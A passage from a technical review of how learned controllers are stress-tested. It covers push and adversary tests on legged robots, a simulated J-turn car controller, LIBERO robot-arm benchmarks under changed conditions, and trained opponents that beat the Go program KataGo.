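They trained each method 20 times on two simulated machines, a cart with a single pendulum and a cart with a double pendulum. For the tests, they removed the adversary and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The table gives the average cost for the single pendulum, where lower is better. The force of 6 was well above the adversary's limit of 2.5. The mass column gives the result for the worst combination of masses tested.

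| Conditions in training | Constant force of 6 | Changed masses |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal plant only | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random force | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Adversary that maximises cost | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Adversary that maximises the ratio | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Training with random masses gave the best result when the masses changed but the worst under a constant force. The training range included every mass tested, so the best result was within the training conditions. Training with either adversary was not clearly better than training on the nominal plant alone.

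The ratio worked much better on the double pendulum, which is harder to balance. Under a force of 4, policies trained this way fell in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for five other methods. But at a force of 6, just outside the adversary's limit of 5, they fell in 78 per cent of runs. With a light lower link and a heavy upper one, their cost was nearly four times that of the best method. Lee and Lee note that a constant force is not a worst-case test, because it is not chosen to exploit the controller.

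### A test with 60 kinds of push

*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports a large push test on a simulated Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot. The learned policy adjusts the robot's target speed, foot forces, foot placement, body height and stepping rhythm 100 times a second, and a conventional controller turns these targets into joint torques. The policy receives only the robot's current state as input.

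They compared this system with a fixed model-based controller, which uses a simplified model of the robot to plan its foot forces. Each push was a sudden change in the body's velocity. They tested six directions (forward, backward, left, right, up and down) and ten sizes, from 0.5 to 5 metres per second, for a total of 60 conditions. The largest push has the same impulse as a force of 375 newtons, about two and a half times the robot's weight, acting for a fifth of a second.

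Banuş and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition for each of three separately trained policies and for the model-based controller. In each trial, the robot trotted over flat ground at about 0.8 metres per second and received one push at a random point in its stride. It survived if its body touched nothing, rolled no more than 46° and pitched no more than 57° during the next 5.5 seconds.

Mean survival was 77.29 per cent for the learned system and 50.35 per cent for the model-based controller. The standard deviation between the three trained policies was 1.15 percentage points. With 6,000 trials per controller, chance variation in the trials cannot explain a gap of 27 points. The largest improvements were against sideways pushes. Half the runs failed at a leftward push of 2.26 metres per second with the model-based controller and 4.19 with the learned system. For pushes to the right, the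 figures were 1.96 and 3.80.

The average depends heavily on the list of pushes. All three learned policies survived every push up to 2 metres per second, so they would have averaged 100 per cent on a list that ended there. They averaged about 62 per cent on the larger pushes. The average also does not show differences between directions. When Banuş and colleagues trained a policy without control over foot placement, mean survival dropped by 10.8 points, mostly because of sideways pushes, but the robot coped better with downward ones.

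Unlike the fixed model-based controller, the learned policies had been trained on the same kind of push used in the test, in the same six directions, at up to 3 metres per second. So 36 of the 60 test conditions lay within the training range, and the other 24 used stronger pushes of the same kind.

Banuş and colleagues caution that they compared complete systems, which differ in their measurements, objectives, training and update rates, so the result does not show that their way of dividing the work between learned and conventional parts is the best. A third system, a policy that sets joint positions directly, survived 54.01 per cent of the pushes, and they say training it for this test could improve its score. They also note that a robot can survive a push without returning to the commanded motion. They did not test pushes that make the body rotate, or any real robot.

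### Searching for the worst push

The timing of a push can matter more than its strength. Suppose a robot's body sways after a push and each half-swing is 73 per cent as large as the one before. If a steady push eventually shifts the body by one unit, the body first overshoots to 1.73 units. If the push instead reverses direction with every half-swing, its effects add up to

1.73 × (1 + 0.73 + 0.73² + …) ≈ 6.4 units.

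A robot that falls at five units would survive any steady push of this strength, but a sequence of pushes of the same strength lasting five half-swings would knock it over. Engineers generally have to search for such a sequence when the policy is a neural network.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to find such sequences for fixed walking policies, much as researchers train opponents to beat fixed game-playing programs. They first attacked a simple policy that controlled the four-legged robot ANYmal as it walked on flat ground in simulation. At every step, the adversary received the robot's state and applied a push of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

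They also tried four standard tests with pushes of the same strength: a constant push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a maximum-strength push in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary made the robot fall every time. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate under the standard tests was probably below about 0.3 per cent.

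People were much less successful than automated adversaries at toppling the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and part of the steering. Three succeeded, with average times ranging from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An automated adversary limited to similar information and five changes a second took 1.4 seconds.

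The second target was a policy that the team CERBERUS had used in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. It combines measurements of the terrain with a memory of recent events, and it rarely fails in practice. The search could change three things, all within narrow limits:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning;
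- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3° about each axis;
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons.

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a complete reversal took at least 0.4 seconds. The 3° limit was realistic because the robot's orientation estimate had been wrong by almost that much while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

The adversary toppled the robot in simulation by controlling only the commands and the orientation estimate. The same attack made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, and Shi and colleagues stopped the test before it fell. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

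Within these limits, attacks on a single input never succeeded, but attacks on every combination of two inputs did. Similarly, only a combined change destabilised the spinning satellite. On simulated stairs, the adversary steered the robot to the edge of a step and then made it fall.

The threshold between 2° and 3° resembles a stability margin, but unlike a disk margin, it doesn't guarantee robustness to smaller errors, because a better adversary might succeed at 2°.

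The adversary's objective also affects the result. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary just for lowering the simple policy's normal reward, it made the robot walk badly but never fall. An engineer who tried only this objective might have concluded that the policy was robust. Shi and colleagues penalised their successful adversaries for every moment the robot stayed up and rewarded them for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors.

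A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary could still topple it. If each random push could take one of eight directions, a particular two-second sequence of ten pushes would occur about once in a billion attempts. Training with random pushes may therefore never include the few sequences that exploit a policy's rhythm.

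The same kind of attack also worked in simulation on a conventional model-based controller for another four-legged robot, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition policy, replacing its random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 per cent of the time. They kept this proportion low because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. A newly trained adversary could not topple a robot running the improved policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy had quickly failed. The extra training had almost no effect on accuracy in simulation, changing the average speed error by at most 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains.

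This approach can miss weaknesses because each search tends to settle on one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues trained the simple policy with random pushes mainly from the front and back, which left it vulnerable to sideways ones. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary defeated it with pushes to the right. Another round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides. The researchers say that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They did not search for attacks on the 208 terrain measurements that the competition policy receives, although they suspect that these are vulnerable too.

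Neither Lee and Lee (2026) nor Banuş and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search on a legged robot. Lee and Lee used an adversary only in training, on simulated pendulums, while Banuş and colleagues tested a walking robot with pushes from a fixed list. Each run contained a single push, so the robot's perfect record up to 2 metres per second does not show whether it would withstand two such pushes half a stride apart.

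## Learned policies retested under conditions that training held fixed

Banuş and colleagues tested their walking policies with the same kind of push they had used in training. A stricter retest changes something that training held fixed, such as the road surface, the starting state or the camera position. Researchers ran such retests in 2025 and 2026 on a car that spins round at speed and on robot arms that follow written instructions. Success rates fell sharply in both cases, though the design of the retest accounts for part of the car's drop.

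### A learned J-turn

In a J-turn, a driver reverses at speed, steers hard to spin the car through 180°, and drives forwards in the original direction of travel. *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) uses large language models to find the control commands for this manoeuvre. One model generates throttle, steering and brake settings, and another rejects or corrects any that break physical or safety limits. The driving simulator CARLA then runs the manoeuvre. The models receive the result in words, for example that the car overshot by 12°, and revise the settings without any change to their own weights.

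The score to be minimised was

L = α₁ × (final heading error) + α₂ × (1 after a collision, otherwise 0) + α₃ × (jerk),

where jerk is the rate of change of acceleration and the α's are weights. A run succeeded if the car ended within 10° of a half-turn. A sedan succeeded in 90.11 per cent of runs and a sports coupé in 70.57 per cent, always from the same starting state. These runs appear to include some in which the models were still revising their settings, so 90.11 per cent may describe the search as a whole rather than one finished policy.

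The policy runs through five phases in order, each with a fixed command. The car's measured motion determines only when the next phase begins, and the policy cannot undo a switch that comes too early or too late. The two most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer.

Gain and phase margins have no direct meaning for such a manoeuvre, because the car does not stay near a steady state. Even in normal runs, its sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going) reaches about five times the value at which the car is stable without control. Engineers must therefore rely mainly on trials.

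### A grid of 1,152 trials

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) retested the method in CARLA. "Training-independent" refers to the test conditions. The team was not independent of the method's developers, as Arab had helped develop it and had published an earlier learned J-turn controller with Yi.

Most of the test parameters were chosen by asking how the manoeuvre could exceed a physical limit and which conditions would make that more likely. This approach follows ISO 21448, a car-safety standard for systems that perform badly even though no part has malfunctioned.

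| Parameter | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Weather (road friction) | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Time the simulation continues afterwards | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

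The time of day and the continuation time should have no effect, so they served as a check on the test. Every combination ran once, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials.

A trial was accepted only if the car turned through 180°, give or take 10°, while the J-turn controller was active, and had settled by the time the controller handed back control. A settled car rotated at no more than 20° per second, with at most 15° of sideslip, for the last half-second before the handover. The training score did not include the settling condition, so a car still spinning through the right heading could score as well as one that had settled on it.

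The car completed the turn in only 215 trials, and in 20 of those it was still rotating or sliding at hand-off, which left 195 accepted trials, or 16.9 per cent. It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°, and too far in 271.

### How much of the drop is the policy's

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11 to 16.9 per cent to the test conditions. But two of those conditions were the switching thresholds, which the policy normally sets itself. A trial with the speed threshold forced to 18 metres per second measures how well the schedule tolerates a badly timed switch, not how often the trained policy would fail on an unfamiliar road. The researchers do not report which thresholds the policy had chosen.

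The acceptance rate depended strongly on the speed and heading thresholds. With six of the twelve threshold pairs, none of the 96 trials was accepted. With a speed threshold of 10 metres per second, acceptance was between 37.5 and 56.2 per cent, depending on the heading threshold. A speed threshold of 6 metres per second and a heading threshold of 75° gave 43.8 per cent, and the two remaining pairs gave 12.5 and 2.1 per cent.

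Every trial that started after a wait of 0.5 seconds failed. The best pair of thresholds had 54 accepted trials out of 96, but a quarter of the 96 had this short wait, and without them the rate is 54 out of 72, or 75 per cent. Only 14 of the 195 accepted trials in the whole grid were in fog, so at most 14 of the best pair's successes were. Excluding its fog trials as well leaves 54 trials, of which between 40 and 54 succeeded. At its best setting, the schedule may therefore have been about as reliable as originally reported. These figures are somewhat inflated, however, because the pair was chosen as the best of twelve after the results were known. The same bias inflates the scores of policies selected in a simulator.

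The number of trials also overstates the variety of conditions. Acceptance was 16.8 per cent by day and 17.0 per cent at night, and it barely changed with the continuation time. The grid therefore contains 192 materially different conditions, each run six times.

The failures after the short wait are the clearest evidence of a weakness. The car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road, a state that training never included. Real cars do not start this way, but an emergency manoeuvre might well begin while a car is braking or leaning in a bend.

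The weather results are harder to interpret. Acceptance was 4.9 per cent in fog, but the car was also already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when those trials began, so the effect of fog cannot be separated from that of the initial speed. Acceptance was 22.6 per cent in rain, where friction was lowest, slightly higher than the 20.1 per cent in clear and cloudy weather.

### A looser score and the wrong setting

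CARLA trials in this test setup also had a built-in score. It counted a trial as a success if the heading change over the whole run, including the time after hand-off, had an error of no more than 25° and the simulator reported no collision. By this score, 156 trials succeeded, but only 80 of them passed the stricter test.

The looser score was highest, at 54.2 per cent, for a speed of 18 metres per second and a heading threshold of 105°. Under the stricter test, no trial with that setting completed the turn, which made it one of the worst in the grid. The car's controlled rotation typically ended at 158°, already within the 25° tolerance, and the car then coasted further round after hand-off.

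The looser score also rejected 115 trials that the stricter test accepted. It rejected 73 of them only because a collision flag was raised while the simulator was resetting the scene. In the other 42, the car's heading drifted after hand-off.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues describe the built-in score as similar to the training score, but the resemblance is limited because the training score penalised every degree of heading error and the original success criterion allowed only 10°. Their comparison is better evidence against a wide tolerance and a badly chosen measuring period than against the original objective. Training did lack the requirement to be settled, but that requirement removed only 20 trials.

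### Coverage of a test grid

Testers often report coverage, the share of possible conditions they have tried. A simple version counts how many of each parameter's values appear in at least one trial. On this grid, four well-chosen trials would give full coverage by that measure, because no parameter has more than four values.

Measuring the effect of one threshold at a time can mislead, because that effect can depend on where the other threshold is set. A later counter-steer helped when the speed threshold was 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn when it was 6.

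Chandra Shekar and colleagues measured how much of the boundary between accepted and rejected conditions a search had found. All 195 accepted trials lay on this boundary, so changing a single parameter by one step could turn any of them into a failure.

They then tried to recover the results with fewer trials. Their search started with the extreme combinations, repeatedly halved the interval between an accepted and a rejected trial, tested the middle of the grid, and finally moved outwards from each accepted trial. It stopped after 631 trials, having tried every value of every parameter, and found 181 of the 195 accepted conditions. The 14 it missed were in the two small regions with speeds of 14 and 18 metres per second.

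Missing a small region where a policy succeeds does little harm. But if a policy works almost everywhere, the small regions would be where it fails, and this kind of search could miss those just as easily.

### Two turns in a car park

The simulated forces were not physically possible. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than about 0.9 g, or 8.8 metres per second squared. The average peak in the accepted trials was 17.0 metres per second squared, and some development runs reached about 4.9 g, yet the simulated body hardly leaned. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. If the simulated tyres can exceed their friction limit, the good results in simulated rain are weak evidence of good performance on a real wet road.

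An instrumented Mini Cooper S performed two real J-turns in an open car park at about 6 metres per second, in a region where the simulation predicted success.

| | First real turn | Second real turn | Accepted simulated trials (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.0 |
| Peak rotation rate (°/s) | 40.0 | 127.8 | 150.0 |
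| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

Both turns met the 10° tolerance, the second by less than a degree. The researchers conclude that heading change, sideslip and rotation rate relative to speed carry over from simulation to the real car, while forces and roll do not. Two runs are weak evidence for this, especially since their rotation rates differed by a factor of three. Even a policy that failed half the time would complete both turns one time in four. For safety, the team drove only where the simulator predicted success, so the real runs could not test its predictions of failure.

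### Removing ice from training

A cleaner way to measure the effect of omitting a condition from training is to compare two policies that differ only in whether they trained under it. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, did this for a car following a fast lap of a racetrack.

The detailed simulator, BeamNG, ran only about two steps per second during training. Researchers recorded eight hours of human driving in it, half on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice, and fitted fast models of the car to the data. One was a physics-based model with a learned correction. Another was a transformer, a neural network that predicts the next motion from recent ones without built-in physics. Policies were trained in these models at about 6,000 steps per second and were then run in BeamNG without further training.

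The policies completed the 2.8-kilometre lap on plain asphalt. The researchers then added seven patches of ice and measured the percentage of the lap the car covered before it spun out, averaged over ten runs.

| Car model used in training | Trained on asphalt and ice | Trained on asphalt only |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based with learned correction | 83.4 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | 58.7 | 19.0 |

The results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations from 12.7 to 22.3 points, but not enough to explain the differences. The ten runs do not show how much the results would vary if the team retrained each policy. All tests were in simulation, and even the best policy usually lost control before finishing the lap.

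When Gu and colleagues tested the policies on icy turns in the fast models, training with ice raised the success rate for the physics-based model only from 18.0 to 19.5 per cent, whereas in BeamNG it doubled the distance. The transformer predicted the car's motion on asphalt more accurately than the uncorrected physics-based model, but its policies drove less far on ice. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit small errors in a very flexible model.

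Telling policies which surface they were on, in both training and testing, reduced the best policy's distance from 83.4 to 28.8 per cent. Gu and colleagues think the policy given this information had learned to rely on the model's imperfect version of ice, while the policy without it had to react to the car's actual sliding.

### A claim of robustness under unseen limits

Agyei and Sarhadi (2026), in *Generalist AI Control*, report a more favourable result. They trained a single neural network to imitate separate LQI controllers (LQRs with an added integrator that removes lasting errors) for 25 plants, including a chemical reactor, an underwater vehicle and a small drone. The network receives a label for the plant it is controlling and cannot handle a plant it was not trained on.

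One test limited the actuator force on two masses joined by a spring. At a limit of 0.25, the LQI controller became unstable while the network still followed its target. That limit is less than a fifth of the network's largest command in a normal unit step on this plant, which is 1.34. Another test limited how fast the input to the chemical reactor could change, and the LQI controller oscillated while the network did not.

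These limits act inside the feedback loop and were absent from training, so they do test the network outside its training conditions. Its advantage over the LQI controller is less impressive, because the LQI controller's integrator wound up while the actuator was at its limit, and the controller apparently lacked the standard corrections for wind-up. The network calculates each command from the last eight samples and has no such integrator, which may be why it performed better.

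In the other tests, Agyei and Sarhadi stayed closer to the training conditions, adding only measurement noise and outside disturbances. With these added, the network's output on the spring system varied slightly more than the LQI controller's. The perturbation results cover two of the 25 plants. They do not establish a stability margin, because the researchers did not change a mass or the loop gain, or add a delay, in any of these tests. The test on a real drone is better evidence of tolerance to model error, because the network controlled the drone's height about as well as in simulation, despite delays and airflow that the model omitted.

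### Robot arms that see and read

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a network already trained to relate images to text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations. Many compare their models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, where scores above 95 per cent are common.

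LIBERO tests models on the same tasks used to train them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the initial positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the average loss, calculated from the paper's published scores, and the success rates of two models that scored 97.1 and 94.2 per cent on the standard tasks.

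| What changed | Average loss over ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π₀ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background textures | 23 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Changes to the camera position and starting pose reduced success the most. Some changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or by as much as 75° around the scene. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials, compared with 16.8 per cent for the version without one.

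When two changes were applied to OpenVLA-OFT together, its success rate was consistently lower than it would have been if their effects were independent. For example, if one change left a model with 60 per cent of its normal success rate and another left it with 40 per cent, independent effects would together leave it with 24 per cent, the product of the two.

### Moved objects and ignored instructions

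Zhou and colleagues found that three models with standard scores above 90 per cent almost always failed when objects were moved far enough or the task changed. On one suite, the strongest model, π₀.₅, still succeeded in 38 per cent of trials with moved objects, while the other two scored zero. When the researchers removed the target object, the arm reached for the object's usual position and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

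Fei and colleagues obtained similar results. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on the suite that varies the objects. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original one. The small loss from reworded instructions therefore did not show that the models understood them. A policy that ignores an input will pass any test that varies the input without changing the correct action, so detecting this also requires changes that call for a different action.

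Later tests found that rewording the instruction can greatly affect performance. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Para rewrites the instruction but leaves the physical scene and the success criterion unchanged. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models that scored 97 to 99 per cent on the standard tasks scored 46 to 76 per cent on the rewritten ones. These tasks come from a suite that uses the same scene for different goals, so the image alone does not show which goal to pursue. This may explain part of the discrepancy, although Fei and colleagues reported a large loss from blank instructions only on the suite of long tasks.

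The new model in *CoBoVLA* had a lower standard score, 91.4 per cent, but kept 81.1 per cent after rewording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that rankings also depend on what the tester changes. One model ranked second for robustness to the LIBERO-Plus changes but fifth for robustness to rewording.

### Retraining and newer models

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent under changes of starting pose. The same automated procedure generated the training variations and the test, so the camera result shows the effect of bringing a condition inside the training range, as domain randomisation does.

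Models from 2026 lose less performance under changed conditions than earlier ones, though progress has been uneven. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75 per cent on the standard tasks and 80.03 per cent on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without additional training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports corresponding scores of 98.2 and 87.8 per cent for a model trained only on the standard demonstrations. That model scored 96.2 per cent with altered starting poses, which had been one of the two most harmful changes a year earlier, but the method did not solve the problem of large changes in viewpoint or object layout. The baseline model in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) scored 96.0 per cent under altered lighting but only 48.2 per cent under camera changes and 51.4 per cent with new starting poses.

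*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy that performed worse when target objects were moved, even though it was given their correct locations. The fault therefore lay in how the policy adapted its movements, not in finding the objects.

LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) calculates that with about 2,500 variants per suite, the standard error of a suite's score is below one percentage point. All the variants derive from the same 40 tasks, about 250 from each, so this standard error applies to the average over these variants, not to performance on new tasks or under other kinds of change.

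*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) uses a longer list of 22 kinds of change at three levels of severity, and also alters the robot's commands and its sense of its own position. In 93,800 runs of seven policies, two that both scored 95.00 per cent on the standard tasks differed by 7.71 points after the changes. Distracting instructions reduced two policies' scores almost to zero, and another policy was especially vulnerable to motion blur.

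## Go programs beaten by trained opponents

In the robot-arm benchmarks, testers list the changes in conditions in advance, but in a game an opponent picks the conditions and tries to make the policy lose. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, can beat the best human players on even terms. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won almost every game against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the new program. An opponent like this, which wins by leading its target into mistakes, is called an adversarial policy.

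### What KataGo learns from playing itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass.

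KataGo's neural network estimates how promising each move is and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out the promising moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Each step of this search is a visit, and more visits per move make the program stronger. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the program trains by playing against itself with search. The network learns to predict the moves the search prefers and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search stronger, which provides better games to learn from.

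KataGo trains on positions it reaches when playing against itself. A policy scores 50 per cent against an exact copy, however serious its weaknesses. If both sides misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistake. If a misjudged shape decided one self-play game in 100,000, fixing the error would raise the program's win rate against its old version by at most 0.001 percentage points, so self-play would do little to correct it.

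### An opponent trained against a frozen victim

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a KataGo network and trained a new network against it. The new network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run KataGo on any position, but not access to its weights. The new network trained first against an early version of KataGo without search, then against stronger versions and deeper searches as its win rate rose.

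The first opponent exploited the scoring rules for computer Go, which do not count an area for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones cannot avoid capture. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass while behind under these rules. Training this opponent took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

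Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The table shows the results of the second opponent, using 600 visits per move, against the unpatched version.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72 |

The opponent won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games and is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but it still shows that extra search is not a practical defence.

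Wang and colleagues estimated that the opponent was trained with 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo. A later estimate, based on a higher figure for KataGo's compute, is 10 per cent.

### Groups that form a ring

In a typical loss, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, while more of the opponent's stones surround the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which amateurs almost always do. But it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the opponent captures the ring. The companion website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

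Wu told Go Magic that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He thinks they rely on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One such rule concerns eyes, the empty points enclosed by a group that help it avoid capture. An eye is usually secure if the opponent holds fewer than two of the four points diagonally next to it, but this rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are very rare in training games, so networks see few examples that would correct the error.

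Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the opponent was still using KataGo's network to predict both programs' moves.

People transferred the attack more successfully. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players later used similar attacks against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt, so someone can learn an attack on an open program and use it on one they cannot inspect.

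### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. The original opponent soon lost almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the defended network, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tested two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds of training, each time training the victim against the latest opponent and then the opponent against the improved victim. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from nearby points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.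 This tested whether the local processing caused the error.

The table gives the win rates of newly trained opponents against each network. The last column compares the compute used to train each opponent, including any earlier opponent it started from, with the compute used to train the victim. A dash means the paper's summary table gives no figure.

| Victim | Opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits (%) | At 65,536 visits (%) | Opponent's training compute (% of victim's) |
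|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, trained on known attacks, May 2024 | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 59 | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78 | 467 |

Every opponent in the table won by capturing a ring, but the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied. These variations make little difference to a human defender, but each network seems to have learned a defence against particular versions of the attack that did not work reliably against new ones.

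Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 network. The opponent set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper searches.

The nine rounds of repair did help against attacks already seen. With enough search, each repaired network beat the opponent it had trained against in over 95 per cent of games. But the repairs weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the final repaired one in 66 per cent of games. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the victim could learn from.

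The transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but reached top-human level at 32,768 visits. It had trained only on its own games, yet the original opponent, without any adjustment, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never explore the positions that expose a shared error.

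Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44 per cent with a convolutional network to 23.91 per cent with the mixed one. But they tested a fixed set of known attacks, and the earlier defences had also done well against those before new opponents defeated them.

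### The position in 2026

According to its public training log, KataGo released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching to them for self-play in late August. The networks are described there as stronger and more efficient than earlier models, but the log contains no results for ring attacks. No one appears to have published a test in which a new opponent was trained against them. The 2024 transformer was vulnerable, so the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect these networks to be safe.

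In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that hand-made training examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because there are too many possible combinations of rings, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover with examples.

A user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports a similar view from Ke Jie, a champion who once lost to the program AlphaGo. He reportedly said in a livestream that deliberately foolish-looking play can now beat the best programs, even when the programs start with nine extra stones. The post includes no game record, so it adds little to the 2022 results.

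### The attacker's effort as a measure

Engineers can measure the robustness of a feedback loop by increasing the gain or delay until the loop becomes unstable. A Go position has no comparable quantity to increase and no natural scale for the size of a change, since moving one stone can decide the game. A Go program's robustness therefore has to be measured against the opponents it might face.

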